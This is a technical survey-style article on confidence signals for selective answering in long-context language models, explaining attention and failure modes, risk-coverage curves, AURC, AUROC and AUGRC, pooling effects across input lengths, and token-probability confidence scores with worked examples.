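# Confidence signals for selective answering in long-context language models

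## How a model answers from a long input, and when it should decline

A long-context language model can take hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), sometimes millions, in a single input and answer questions about them. People use these models on contracts, case files, code and long conversations. Mai and Attia (2025), in *HELM Long Context*, point out that a model that accepts a long input does not necessarily use it well. It may miss the one sentence that contains the answer, rely on another that contradicts it, or make up an answer when the input contains none.

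Selective answering is a safeguard against these errors. The system computes a confidence score for each answer and returns the answer if the score clears a threshold. Otherwise it abstains, withholding the answer. The score can be any signal, meaning a number computed from the model's run that tends to be higher when the answer is correct. Most signals belong to one of four families, each drawing on a different stage of the computation: the probabilities of the output tokens, statistics of the model's attention, measures taken from its key-value cache, and classifiers trained on its hidden states.

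### From the input to the answer

In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) used a test question simple enough to trace through a model. A long text contains the sentence "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the river's code.

The software first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a vector, a list of numbers. Different models split text differently. The code takes three tokens in Llama 3.2 and OLMo 2 and five in Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2, so even a four-digit answer consists of several tokens, each with its own probability.

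The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. The vector that a token has after a given layer is its hidden state. Inside each layer a number of attention heads work in parallel, and through them a token takes in information from the tokens before it. A head computes a query, a key and a value from every token's hidden state. The dot product of the current token's query with an earlier token's key, multiplied by a constant, gives the earlier token's attention score. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the head passes on the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the evidence has the score $s^*$ and the other tokens have the scores $s_j$, the weight on the evidence is

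$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{e^{s^*} + \sum_{j} e^{s_j}}$$

Suppose the evidence is a single token with a score of 10, and 1,000 tokens of filler each have a score of 0. Since $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, the evidence receives 96% of the attention. One more token with a score of 10, say from a sentence that gives the river a different code, cuts that share to 49%. Filler alone can also reduce the share, to 41% with 32,000 filler tokens and no rival. The effect of length therefore depends on how far the evidence's score exceeds the others. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a theorem that a fixed margin becomes more fragile as the number of distracting tokens grows, assuming their scores are independent and normally distributed. In practice the margin can be wide. In Liu's retrieval task, neutral filler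 barely reduced the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters at 32,000 tokens, while competing sentences eliminated most of it.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same as the model produces new ones, so the software stores them in a key-value cache instead of computing them again at every step. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, needs 128 kilobytes of cache per token at 16-bit precision, or 16 gigabytes for an input of 131,072 tokens. To save memory, some operators compress the cache by dropping, merging or coarsely rounding its entries.

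After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's hidden state by one more matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

Once the model has processed the question, and before it produces any of the answer, its hidden states, its cache, the attention from the last question token and the probabilities for the first answer token can all be measured. The probability of the whole answer can be computed only when the answer is finished. Some commercial interfaces return token log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigned to the tokens it produced. But only those who run the model, in practice its developer or someone using a model with public weights, can access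 its attention weights, cache entries and hidden states.

### Four kinds of failure

The model can get the river's code wrong for four different reasons, and they do not all call for the same response.

A model can answer incorrectly even when the text contains the right answer and nothing contradicts it. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) describes two ways attention can miss such evidence. Both stem from rotary position embedding, a common method of encoding word order that rotates queries and keys by angles depending on their positions, so that attention scores depend on distance as well as content. A head that scores "France" above "chair" for the query "country" at one distance may reverse that order at another. The score may also change so little from one position to the next that the head cannot distinguish neighboring words, which matters when the answer is immediately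 before or after the words that match the question. Across 49 long-context task settings, reasoning tasks suffered mostly from reversed scores, while retrieval tasks suffered mostly from the failure to distinguish neighboring positions.

Wu and colleagues then changed the strength of the fast-rotating components without further training. Accuracy rose by up to 20 percentage points on Qwen3-8B and up to 25 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Since the same models could answer more questions from the same inputs, there is good reason to try again when a model misses evidence, either with changed settings or on a shorter excerpt.

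Now suppose the text also contains a rival statement, a sentence that gives the river's code as 7350, and the model returns 7350. If something in the text settles the conflict, such as a note that 4821 replaced an earlier code, another attempt makes sense because the system can put the two sentences side by side and ask the model again. If nothing in the text favors either number, rereading will not help, and the system should abstain or show the user both.

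Sometimes the text lists codes for the bridge and the forest but never mentions the river. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) examines this case in systems that retrieve passages and give them to a model. It defines a context as sufficient if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to determine which country Ali lives in, since there is a Paris in Texas, but adding a sentence about Ali's train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. Incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory text is insufficient, which includes text that gives two river codes and doesn't resolve the conflict.

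With contexts of at most 6,000 tokens, the leading models of 2024 often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient. They also abstained less when given retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% without it and 18.6% with it. Abstaining is the natural response to missing evidence when the system can't fetch more text, but always abstaining would also discard correct answers. The models correctly answered 35 to 62% of the questions with insufficient context, some from memory, some by inference and some by luck. Whether those answers are worth keeping depends on the use. For example, a lawyer who asks what a contract provides can't use an answer that the model remembered from its training data.

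Cache compression can produce the same outcome even when the text contains the answer. Suppose the software discards the cache entries it rates least useful before the question arrives, including those for 4821. When the model answers, attention cannot retrieve the code, just as if the text had never mentioned the river. The original text still contains the code, though, so the operator can recover it by running the model again with the full cache or on the relevant passage alone.

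Another attempt may also mean passing the question to a different system. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before answering, whether to solve a problem themselves or hand it to a stronger model. On mathematics problems, reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's macro-F1 for these decisions (the average of the F1 scores for the two options, where 1 is perfect) from 0.51 to 0.80 without reducing its ability to solve the problems. The problems were short and self-contained, so the training did not address the separate skill of telling whether the model has missed evidence in a long document or the evidence is not there.

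### Selective answering

*Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey by Wen, Yao and colleagues, defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and gives three reasons for it. The query may be unanswerable, the model's confidence in its answer may be low, or the answer may conflict with human values. Selective answering deals with the first two.

Selective answering needs a model, a score and a threshold. The model produces an answer $\hat{y}$ to an input $x$, and the score $s(x, \hat{y})$ rates that answer. The system returns the answer if $s(x, \hat{y}) \geq \tau$ and abstains otherwise. This decision rule is called the gate, and it can also combine several scores. Raising $\tau$ lowers coverage, the share of questions that the system answers. If the score is informative, raising $\tau$ also lowers selective risk, the share of returned answers that are wrong. The score only has to rank correct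 answers above wrong ones more often than not, so it does not have to be a probability.

Selective answering is older than language models. In 1970 C. K. Chow analyzed pattern recognizers with a reject option, which let them decline to classify an input. Suppose the penalty is 1 for an error, 0 for a correct answer and $d$ for a rejection. If the most likely class has probability $p$, answering has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so the recognizer should reject whenever $1-p$ is greater than $d$. If $d = 0.2$, it answers only when $p$ is at least 0.8. In 2010 Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener developed a general theory that treats the classifier and the function that decides whether to use its output as a pair. They studied how much error such a pair can avoid at a given level of coverage. Wen and colleagues cite, among the early work on language models, a 2020 paper by Kamath and colleagues, who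 trained a second model to predict whether a question-answering model was right and abstained when an error seemed likely.

Chow's rule assumes that $p$ is the true probability of being correct, but a language model gives the probability of a string of tokens given the text before it. When that text contains the rival code 7350, a high probability for "7350" may accurately reflect the text even though the answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues add that whether a question has an answer at all is hard to express in terms of model confidence. These are the main reasons to doubt that output confidence alone should decide whether a model answers, and to ask what attention, cache and hidden-state signals could contribute.

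### Long-context tests and current scores

RULER is a set of 13 tasks that extends the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model must find one sentence planted in a long text. The tasks cover retrieval, tracing a chain of references through the input, aggregating information from many places, and question answering.

Developers now report results on harder tests. In MRCR, the input is a long conversation in which a user makes the same request several times, and the model must reproduce the reply to one particular occurrence. The 8-needle version contains eight such requests, so the model must distinguish the right reply from seven near-copies. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of that model, reports a score of 100.0% for inputs of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% for inputs of up to a million. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash* reports results on the company's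 own version of MRCR. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the developer website Agentpedia relays GraphWalks scores from the model's system card. In GraphWalks, the input describes a network, and the model must list the nodes that answer a query about it.

| Model | Test | Shorter inputs | Longest inputs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI MRCR v2, 8 needles | 100.0% (256K–512K tokens) | 96.3% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |
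| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI MRCR v2, 8 needles | 91.5% (256K–512K) | 73.8% (512K–1M) | OpenAI |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google DeepMind MRCR v2, 8 needles | 91.8% (128K, average) | 54.0% (1M) | Google DeepMind |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, breadth-first search | 91.1 F1 (256K) | 79.4 F1 (1M) | Agentpedia |
| Claude Mythos 5 | GraphWalks, parent nodes | – | 97.5 F1 (1M) | Agentpedia |

Comparisons within a row are sound, and they show that most of these models still lose accuracy as the input approaches a million tokens, with GPT-6 Astra losing by far the least. The rows can't be used to rank the three companies, because the tests differ and OpenAI left the cells for its competitors blank. All three companies have since released newer models. Every MRCR question has its answer somewhere in the conversation, so a perfect score means that the model missed no evidence and confused no near-copies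 on that test. It doesn't measure how often the model would invent an answer if the evidence were absent.

Independent figures for general long-context ability are becoming harder to find. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, now lists its general long-context test under legacy evaluations and a medical one among its additional tests, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

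## Risk-coverage curves and other ways to score a signal

A benchmark such as MRCR counts how many questions a model answers correctly. To judge a confidence signal, we need to measure how many errors the system avoids by withholding low-scoring answers, and how many correct answers it loses. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of them right with one that answers 80% and gets 90% of them right. Over all questions, the first is right on 4.95% and wrong on 0.05%, while the second is right on 72% and wrong on 8%. These figures don't show which model abstains better, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions on which it was most confident. A fair comparison has both models answer the same share of questions.

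### Coverage, selective risk and the curve

Suppose a test has $N$ questions. Let $s_i$ be the score of answer $i$, and let $e_i$ be 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. At a threshold $\tau$, coverage and selective risk are

$$c(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[s_i \geq \tau], \qquad r(\tau) = \frac{\sum_{i} e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \geq \tau]}{\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}[s_i \geq \tau]}$$

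where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Lowering the threshold one answer at a time and plotting risk against coverage gives the risk-coverage curve.

Take ten answers which, from most to least confident, are right, right, right, wrong, right, right, wrong, right, wrong, wrong.

| Answers returned | Last one added | Errors so far | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
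| 1 | right | 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | right | 0 | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | right | 0 | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 1 | 40% | 25.0% |
| 5 | right | 1 | 50% | 20.0% |
| 6 | right | 1 | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | wrong | 2 | 70% | 28.6% |
| 8 | right | 2 | 80% | 25.0% |
| 9 | wrong | 3 | 90% | 33.3% |
| 10 | wrong | 4 | 100% | 40.0% |

An operator who must answer 80% of questions can read the risk at that coverage from the curve, 25%. One who can tolerate a risk of at most 20% can answer up to 60% of questions. Risk can rise or fall as coverage increases, so finding the highest coverage within a limit requires checking every threshold. For example, risk is above 25% at 70% coverage but back within that limit at 80%. Guaranteeing that risk stays within the limit on new questions takes further statistical work.

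Comparing risk at the same coverage matters most when a change to the system alters how many questions it answers. In *Post-Abstention*, Varshney and Baral (2023) took a model with 11 million parameters that answered questions about short passages and added a second stage that re-examined the questions it had declined. At one threshold, this raised coverage from 87.2% to 97.3% and risk from 28.1% to 31.9%. The second stage still helped, because the original system would have had a risk of 32.8% at 97.3% coverage.

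### Areas under the curve

To compare signals without choosing a threshold, researchers average over all of them. Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, define the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, as

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} r_k$$

where $r_k$ is the risk when the system returns its $k$ most confident answers. Lower is better. The ten risks in the table average 0.189. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets this as the risk to expect if someone picks the target coverage at random.

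Even a perfect ranking, with all six right answers above the four wrong ones, has an AURC of 0.113, because a system that answers more than 60% of these questions has to return some errors. With $m$ wrong answers, the best possible value is

$$\mathrm{AURC}^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{j}{N-m+j}$$

Geifman and colleagues subtract it from the AURC to get the excess AURC, which is 0.076 here. A random ranking has an expected AURC equal to the overall error rate, 0.4. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses that value as the other end of a scale:

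$$\mathrm{relAURC} = \frac{\mathrm{AURC} - \mathrm{AURC}^*}{\mathrm{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \mathrm{AURC}^*}$$

On this scale a perfect ranking gets 0, a random one 1 and the ten answers 0.26.

Papers on language models often report the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) instead. The software library *LM-Polygraph* (2023) used it to benchmark the methods it implements. PRR starts from a curve that shows the average quality of the remaining answers as the system rejects more of them. If $A$ is the area under that curve,

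$$\mathrm{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{signal}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{perfect}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

Quality can be a graded score, such as how faithful a summary is to its source. If answers are scored only as right or wrong and PRR is computed over the whole curve, it equals one minus the relative AURC. For the ten answers, PRR is 0.74.

Many papers score only part of the curve. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025) stops at 50% rejection because rejecting more is rarely practical. *Detecting Hallucinations in SpeechLLMs at Inference Time Using Attention Maps* (2026) stops at 10% for one dataset and 30% for another, in line with how common hallucinations are in each. Stopping at 50% would lower the PRR of the ten answers from 0.74 to 0.60, so PRR values with different cut-offs are not comparable.

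### Ranking and calibration

AUROC compares answers in pairs and makes no use of coverage. Take every pair consisting of one right and one wrong answer. AUROC is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_{+}N_{-}}\sum_{i:\,e_i=0}\;\sum_{j:\,e_j=1}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_j]\right)$$

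Here $N_{+}$ and $N_{-}$ are the numbers of right and wrong answers. Six right and four wrong answers make 24 right-wrong pairs. The wrong answer in fourth place ranks above three right ones, and the wrong answer in seventh place ranks above one. The other 20 pairs are in the correct order, so AUROC is 20/24, or 0.83.

None of these measures tests calibration. A score is calibrated if 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are right, 60% of those with a score of 0.6, and so on. A signal that gave all ten answers a score of 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated on this sample, since six of them are right, but it would be useless for choosing which to withhold. Halving every score from a good signal would spoil its calibration without changing how it ranks the answers.

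The same gap appears when a model makes yes-or-no decisions. Yang and colleagues trained one version of Qwen3-4B on explanations written by a stronger model. It chose to solve 82.4% of a set of short mathematics problems itself, close to the 81.8% it could solve. Yet only 79.0% of its decisions were correct, because it often picked the wrong problems.

Selective answering depends only on how the scores rank the answers. If $h$ is a strictly increasing function, then $s_i \geq \tau$ exactly when $h(s_i) \geq h(\tau)$, so the rescaled scores accept the same answers at threshold $h(\tau)$. The curve and every measure above therefore stay the same. For this purpose, a probability and its logarithm are the same signal. Dividing a log-probability by the number of tokens in the answer can change the ranking, because the divisor varies between answers. Rescaling the scores for short and long inputs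 separately can also change the ranking across the whole test.

### Confident errors and the generalized risk

AURC gives most weight to errors near the top of the ranking. When an error moves up from rank $k+1$ to rank $k$, changing places with a right answer, AURC rises by $1/(Nk)$. With ten answers, a move from second place to first adds 0.1, while a move from last place to ninth adds only 0.011. For large samples, *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) expresses AURC as a weighted error rate,

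$$\mathrm{AURC} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ln(1 - G(s))\cdot e\big]$$

where $G(s)$ is the share of answers with lower scores. An error that outranks 99% of the answers has a weight of 4.6, and one in the middle has a weight of 0.69.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this weighting excessive. On the image dataset CIFAR-10 they found a method with higher accuracy and a better ranking than its competitor, but a worse AURC. A few confident errors made the difference, and many of the images involved were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Their alternative, the generalized risk, divides the number of errors by all questions instead of by those the system answers:

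$$g(\tau) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} e_i\,\mathbf{1}[s_i \geq \tau]$$

The area under this curve, AUGRC, is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer, averaged over coverage. With right-or-wrong grading it depends only on the accuracy $a$ and AUROC:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For the ten answers, this is $0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12$. Moving an error up one place now adds $1/N^2$, wherever the error starts.

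Suppose a second signal puts one error in third place and the other three at the bottom. It also gets 20 of the 24 pairs right.

| Measure | First signal | Second signal | Perfect ranking | Random ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.189 | 0.208 | 0.113 | 0.400 |
| Excess AURC | 0.076 | 0.095 | 0 | 0.287 |
| PRR, whole curve | 0.74 | 0.67 | 1 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.50 |
| AUGRC | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
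| Coverage at a risk of 20% or less | 60% | 70% | 70% | – |

The second signal is worse than the first by AURC, equal to it by AUROC and AUGRC, and better for an operator with a 20% limit on risk. Such disagreements are common in practice. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 scoring methods on six image datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three methods on five of the datasets. AUGRC suits a general comparison of signals, especially when some reference answers may be wrong. But an operator who plans to return only the most confident tenth of answers has good reason to care about errors near the top of the ranking, and should look at the risk at 10% coverage.

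### Separating the signal from the model's accuracy

AURC also depends on how often the model is right, so scores are hard to compare across input lengths when accuracy falls with length. For large samples, a perfect ranking has an AURC of about $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the error rate. If a model gets 90% of short inputs right and 50% of long ones, a random signal on the short inputs appears better than a perfect signal on the long ones, with an AURC of 0.10 against 0.15. Excess AURC also varies with accuracy, and a random signal gets 0.09 on the short inputs and 0.35 on the long ones. AUGRC depends on accuracy through both terms of its formula.

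These measures therefore work best for comparing signals on the same set of answers. AUROC has no accuracy term, so it is easier to compare across models and context lengths. For the same reason, it can mislead when a method changes the answers, for instance by sampling five and returning the most common. Such a method could have a high AUROC and still return more errors than a simpler one.

Zhang and colleagues split the risk at coverage $c$ into parts that keep the two effects separate:

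$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}$$

Here $r_0$ is the original model's error rate without abstention. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the net number of answers the method corrects (wrong answers it makes right minus right answers it makes wrong), divided by the number of answers returned. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model got wrong. A gate that only filters answers has a $G_{\text{ans}}$ of zero. At 80% coverage in the ten-answer example, both withheld answers are wrong, so the risk is $0.4/0.8 - (0.2/0.8)\times 1 = 0.25$, as in the table.

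### Pooling short and long inputs

Long-context tests usually mix inputs of different lengths, and a single AUROC for the whole mix can be misleading. Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 short inputs and 50 of 100 long inputs correctly, and a signal gives every short input a score of 1 and every long input a score of 0. The AUROC is about 0.74 over all 200 inputs, but only 0.5 within each length, because inputs of the same length all get the same score.

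Pooling the inputs gives 140 right answers, 60 wrong ones and 8,400 pairs. In 3,400 pairs both answers come from inputs of the same length, and each tie earns half a point. In 4,500 pairs a right answer to a short input meets a wrong answer to a long one, and the signal orders them correctly. In the remaining 500 the right answer belongs to the long input, and the order is wrong. So

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{3{,}400 \times 0.5 + 4{,}500 \times 1 + 500 \times 0}{8{,}400} \approx 0.74$$

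AURC is subject to the same effect. It falls from 0.30 for a random ranking to 0.16 for this signal.

The pooled figure reflects a real difference in risk, since withholding every long input would cut the risk from 30% to 10%. But the system would then answer no questions about long inputs, and the operator can already measure length by counting tokens. A confidence signal is therefore useful only if it provides information about errors that input length doesn't.

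Pooling can also hide a good signal. A signal could rank answers perfectly within each length but give every long input a higher score than any short one. It would order only 3,900 of the 8,400 pairs correctly, for a pooled AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. With a separate threshold for each length, the system could use the same signal to return every right answer and no wrong ones.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, gives the general formula:

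$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the share of pairs in which both answers come from the same group. In Bulut's experiments the groups were short mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each by a model with 7 billion parameters. A probe that read the hidden states four tokens into each attempt had a pooled AUROC of 0.849. Within the 22 problems that had a sufficient mix of right and wrong attempts, it averaged 0.496. The probe had picked up which problems were hard, and almost nothing about how a particular attempt was going.

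Other papers report similar gaps. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a score based only on each task's difficulty predicted the failures of AI agents with a pooled AUROC of 0.945, but exactly 0.5 within a task. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026), 99% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer came from different questions, and one measure of token certainty had an AUROC of 0.80 when pooled but only 0.58 within a question.

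A signal that tracks difficulty is still useful for a system that gives one answer per question, because the gate is used to select which questions to decline. Within-question figures matter more for choosing between several attempts at the same question. The operator already knows the context length, unlike the difficulty.

Which of two signals performs better can depend on the mix of inputs. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, reanalyzed 35 uncertainty scores for 11,019 answers by Stable LM 2 12B, drawn from four tests with short inputs. In 239 pairs of scores, one beat the other on all four tests. For 66 of those pairs, the other score came out ahead when the tests were pooled in some mix. None of the 66 reversed after the researchers adjusted each score to have nearly the same distribution on every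 test. In a companion study of image classification with four families of image corruption, however, all 15 consistent winners stayed ahead in every mix.

Signals for long-context models must therefore be compared among inputs of similar length as well as across the whole test. One can compute AUROC in narrow bands of length and average the results, or check whether adding the signal to a length-only predictor improves it. Liu repeated the comparison of predictors within each combination of input length and evidence position, and their ranking did not change. Those experiments used inputs of 512 to 2,048 tokens, and the logarithm of length explained only 2 to 8% of the variation in how much probability the correct answer lost, so length could not have accounted for much. Comparing within lengths matters far more on tests where accuracy drops steeply with length.

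### Small samples, ties, failed runs and grading errors

The left end of a risk-coverage curve is computed from very few answers. In the ten-answer example, the risk is zero at 30% coverage, but three right answers out of three are compatible, at the 95% level, with a true error rate as high as 63%. Even with 1,000 questions, 5% coverage leaves only 50 answers, and 50 right answers out of 50 are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. Dividing the test by length shrinks the samples further. AUROC is undefined for a length band in which the model makes no errors, as would be the case for GPT-6 Astra on MRCR between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens.

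Ties need an ordering rule because a threshold can't separate answers with equal scores. They are frequent when many probabilities round to 1. If the software leaves tied answers in the order of the data file, and the file lists short inputs first, short inputs will rank higher among the ties, which is easy to miss. Averaging results over random orders of the tied answers avoids this.

A risk-coverage curve also has to account for runs that produce no answer. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, which used inputs of about 20,000 tokens, left timeouts, rate-limit errors and rejections for excessive length out of its accuracy figures. That is reasonable for studying how attention fails, but it can make a system that has to serve users look better than it is. Suppose 100 long inputs yield 60 right answers, 20 wrong ones and 20 rejections.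 Leaving out the rejections gives a risk of 25% at full coverage, whereas counting them as abstentions gives the same risk at 80% coverage. Replies such as "I don't know" raise the same issue. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) has its grader label refusals separately from incorrect answers, so they can be counted as abstentions.

Finally, every measure depends on how the answers are graded. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) shows that random grading errors pull AUROC toward 0.5 without favoring any method, while errors that correlate with a signal can change which method scores best. Answer length is one source of such a correlation. The probability of a whole answer falls with every added token, so long answers tend to get low confidence. Some graders that count overlapping words also mark long answers down, even when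 they are right, so the signal appears to detect errors in answers that were actually correct.

Across eight methods, four models and four question-answering datasets, the ranking of methods changed with the grader. Answer length alone did about as well as serious methods under word-overlap grading but came last under language-model grading. Language-model graders also agreed best with people on 450 hand-graded answers. The choice of grader can matter as much as the mix of inputs. In one half of their data, Movahhedrad and colleagues found 62 reversals like those described above, but only 13 held up on the other half under all three grading rules they tried.

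Long inputs can also cause correlated errors between the model and its grader. A grader that reads the same 100,000 tokens as the model may rely on the same rival statement and mark a confident wrong answer as right. Giving the grader a reference answer or the relevant passage instead of the full text removes this risk.

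## Confidence computed from output token probabilities

Confidence scores based on output token probabilities require almost no extra computation, because the model calculates these probabilities anyway. Researchers have tested such scores mostly on short inputs, from a single question to a news article. The results may not carry over to inputs of 100,000 tokens, where the model has much more text to search.

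### Six scores for one answer

Let $x$ be the input, $y_1, \dots, y_L$ the tokens of the answer, and $p_t$ the probability the model assigned to $y_t$ given $x$ and the tokens before $y_t$. Three scores use only these probabilities: the sum of the token log-probabilities, their mean, and the probability of the least likely token.

$$S = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln p_t, \qquad M = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} \ln p_t, \qquad p_{\min} = \min_t p_t$$

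If $S$ is the sum of the answer's token log-probabilities, $e^S$ is the probability of the whole answer, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Many papers report the mean log-probability, $M$, as perplexity, $e^{-M}$, which contains the same information but is lower for more confident answers.

Other scores also use the tokens that the model did not pick. Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position, and mean token entropy averages it over the answer:

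$$H_t = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \ln P(v \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad \bar{H} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L} H_t$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. Since higher values mean less confidence, a gate would use $-\bar{H}$. In *The First Token Knows* (2026), Gabriel and Wang define first-token confidence as

$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H_{t^*}}{\ln K}$$

where $t^*$ is the first token with content, after any spaces, punctuation or prefix such as "Answer:". They compute the entropy over the $K = 100$ most likely tokens, rescaled to add up to one. The sixth score is the gap between the two most likely tokens, $p_t^{(1)} - p_t^{(2)}$.

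Suppose a model answers the question about the river's code with the three tokens "48", "2" and "1", and has these made-up probabilities:

| Position | Token chosen | Alternatives | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "48" (0.60) | "73" (0.30), "None" (0.10) | 0.90 |
| 2 | "2" (0.90) | "3" (0.10) | 0.33 |
| 3 | "1" (0.95) | "7" (0.05) | 0.20 |

The whole answer has a probability of $0.60 \times 0.90 \times 0.95 = 0.513$.

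| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −0.67 |
| Mean log-probability | −0.22 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.60 |
| First-token confidence | 0.805 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.47 |
| Gap between the top two, first token | 0.30 |

If the model answers another question with the single token "yes" at a probability of 0.70, its summed and mean log-probabilities are both −0.36. "Yes" then ranks above the code by sum (−0.36 against −0.67) but below it by mean (−0.36 against −0.22). A system that has to withhold one of the two answers would withhold the code if it used the sum and "yes" if it used the mean.

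First-token confidence can miss uncertainty about later tokens. If the rival code were 4835 instead of 7350, both codes would start with "48", and the model could assign the first token a probability near 1 while splitting the probability for the second token between the two codes. The lowest token probability would still reflect this uncertainty.

### Wording, meaning and the chance of being right

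All six scores describe how the model spreads probability over strings of tokens, but the same answer can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that might name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If these have probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.20, the model gives Paris a total probability of 0.95, but no single wording has more than 0.40. A wrong answer to another question, with only one natural wording and a probability of 0.60, would get a higher summed score than any of these wordings.

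The probability of a meaning $k$ is the total over all its wordings:

$$P(k \mid x) = \sum_{z:\,B(z)=k} P(z \mid x)$$

where $B$ assigns each string $z$ to a meaning. Nobody can list every wording, so researchers estimate the total by sampling answers and grouping them.

Even this total is only the probability that the model will produce an answer with that meaning. It matches the probability that the answer is right only if the model is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that ordinary pretraining tends to produce this calibration. Suppose a model puts 70% of its probability on one meaning in cases where that meaning is right only 60% of the time. Moving some of that probability to other meanings would reduce the training loss, and training should make such an easy improvement if the model can predict, before it starts writing, how its answers will be distributed across meanings.

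More than 650 experiments tested calibration in models with 0.5 to about 70 billion parameters, using four sets of trivia and mathematics questions and sampling 50 answers to each question. Base models, which have had only pretraining, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly. Many models with further training as assistants were not, and most of those were overconfident. In one family based on Mistral 7B, fine-tuning on example answers preserved calibration fairly well, while further training on preferences between answers damaged it.

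Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, found a similar change in the probabilities of the letters A to D on multiple-choice questions. Many instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one letter, whatever the question. They call this polarization and distinguish it from overconfidence. An operator can adjust scores that are consistently too high, but can't recover the differences between questions' scores once they have disappeared.

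However, their evidence for polarization comes mainly from calibration plots, and scores that all fall between 0.99 and 1 can still rank correct answers above incorrect ones. An operator should therefore check how well a model's scores rank its answers, using unrounded log-probabilities, before rejecting the scores.

### Answer length and formatting

Averaging removes the sum's penalty on long answers, but it lets predictable extra words raise the score. If the model writes "The code is 4821" and gives each of the three added words a probability of 0.99, the sum hardly changes, from −0.67 to −0.70. The mean rises from −0.22 to −0.12, although the probabilities of the code's tokens are unchanged. Scoring only those tokens would avoid this.

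The lowest token probability also depends on answer length. If each token independently has a 2% chance of having a probability below 0.5, a five-token answer has a 10% chance of containing such a token, and a 100-token answer has an 87% chance.

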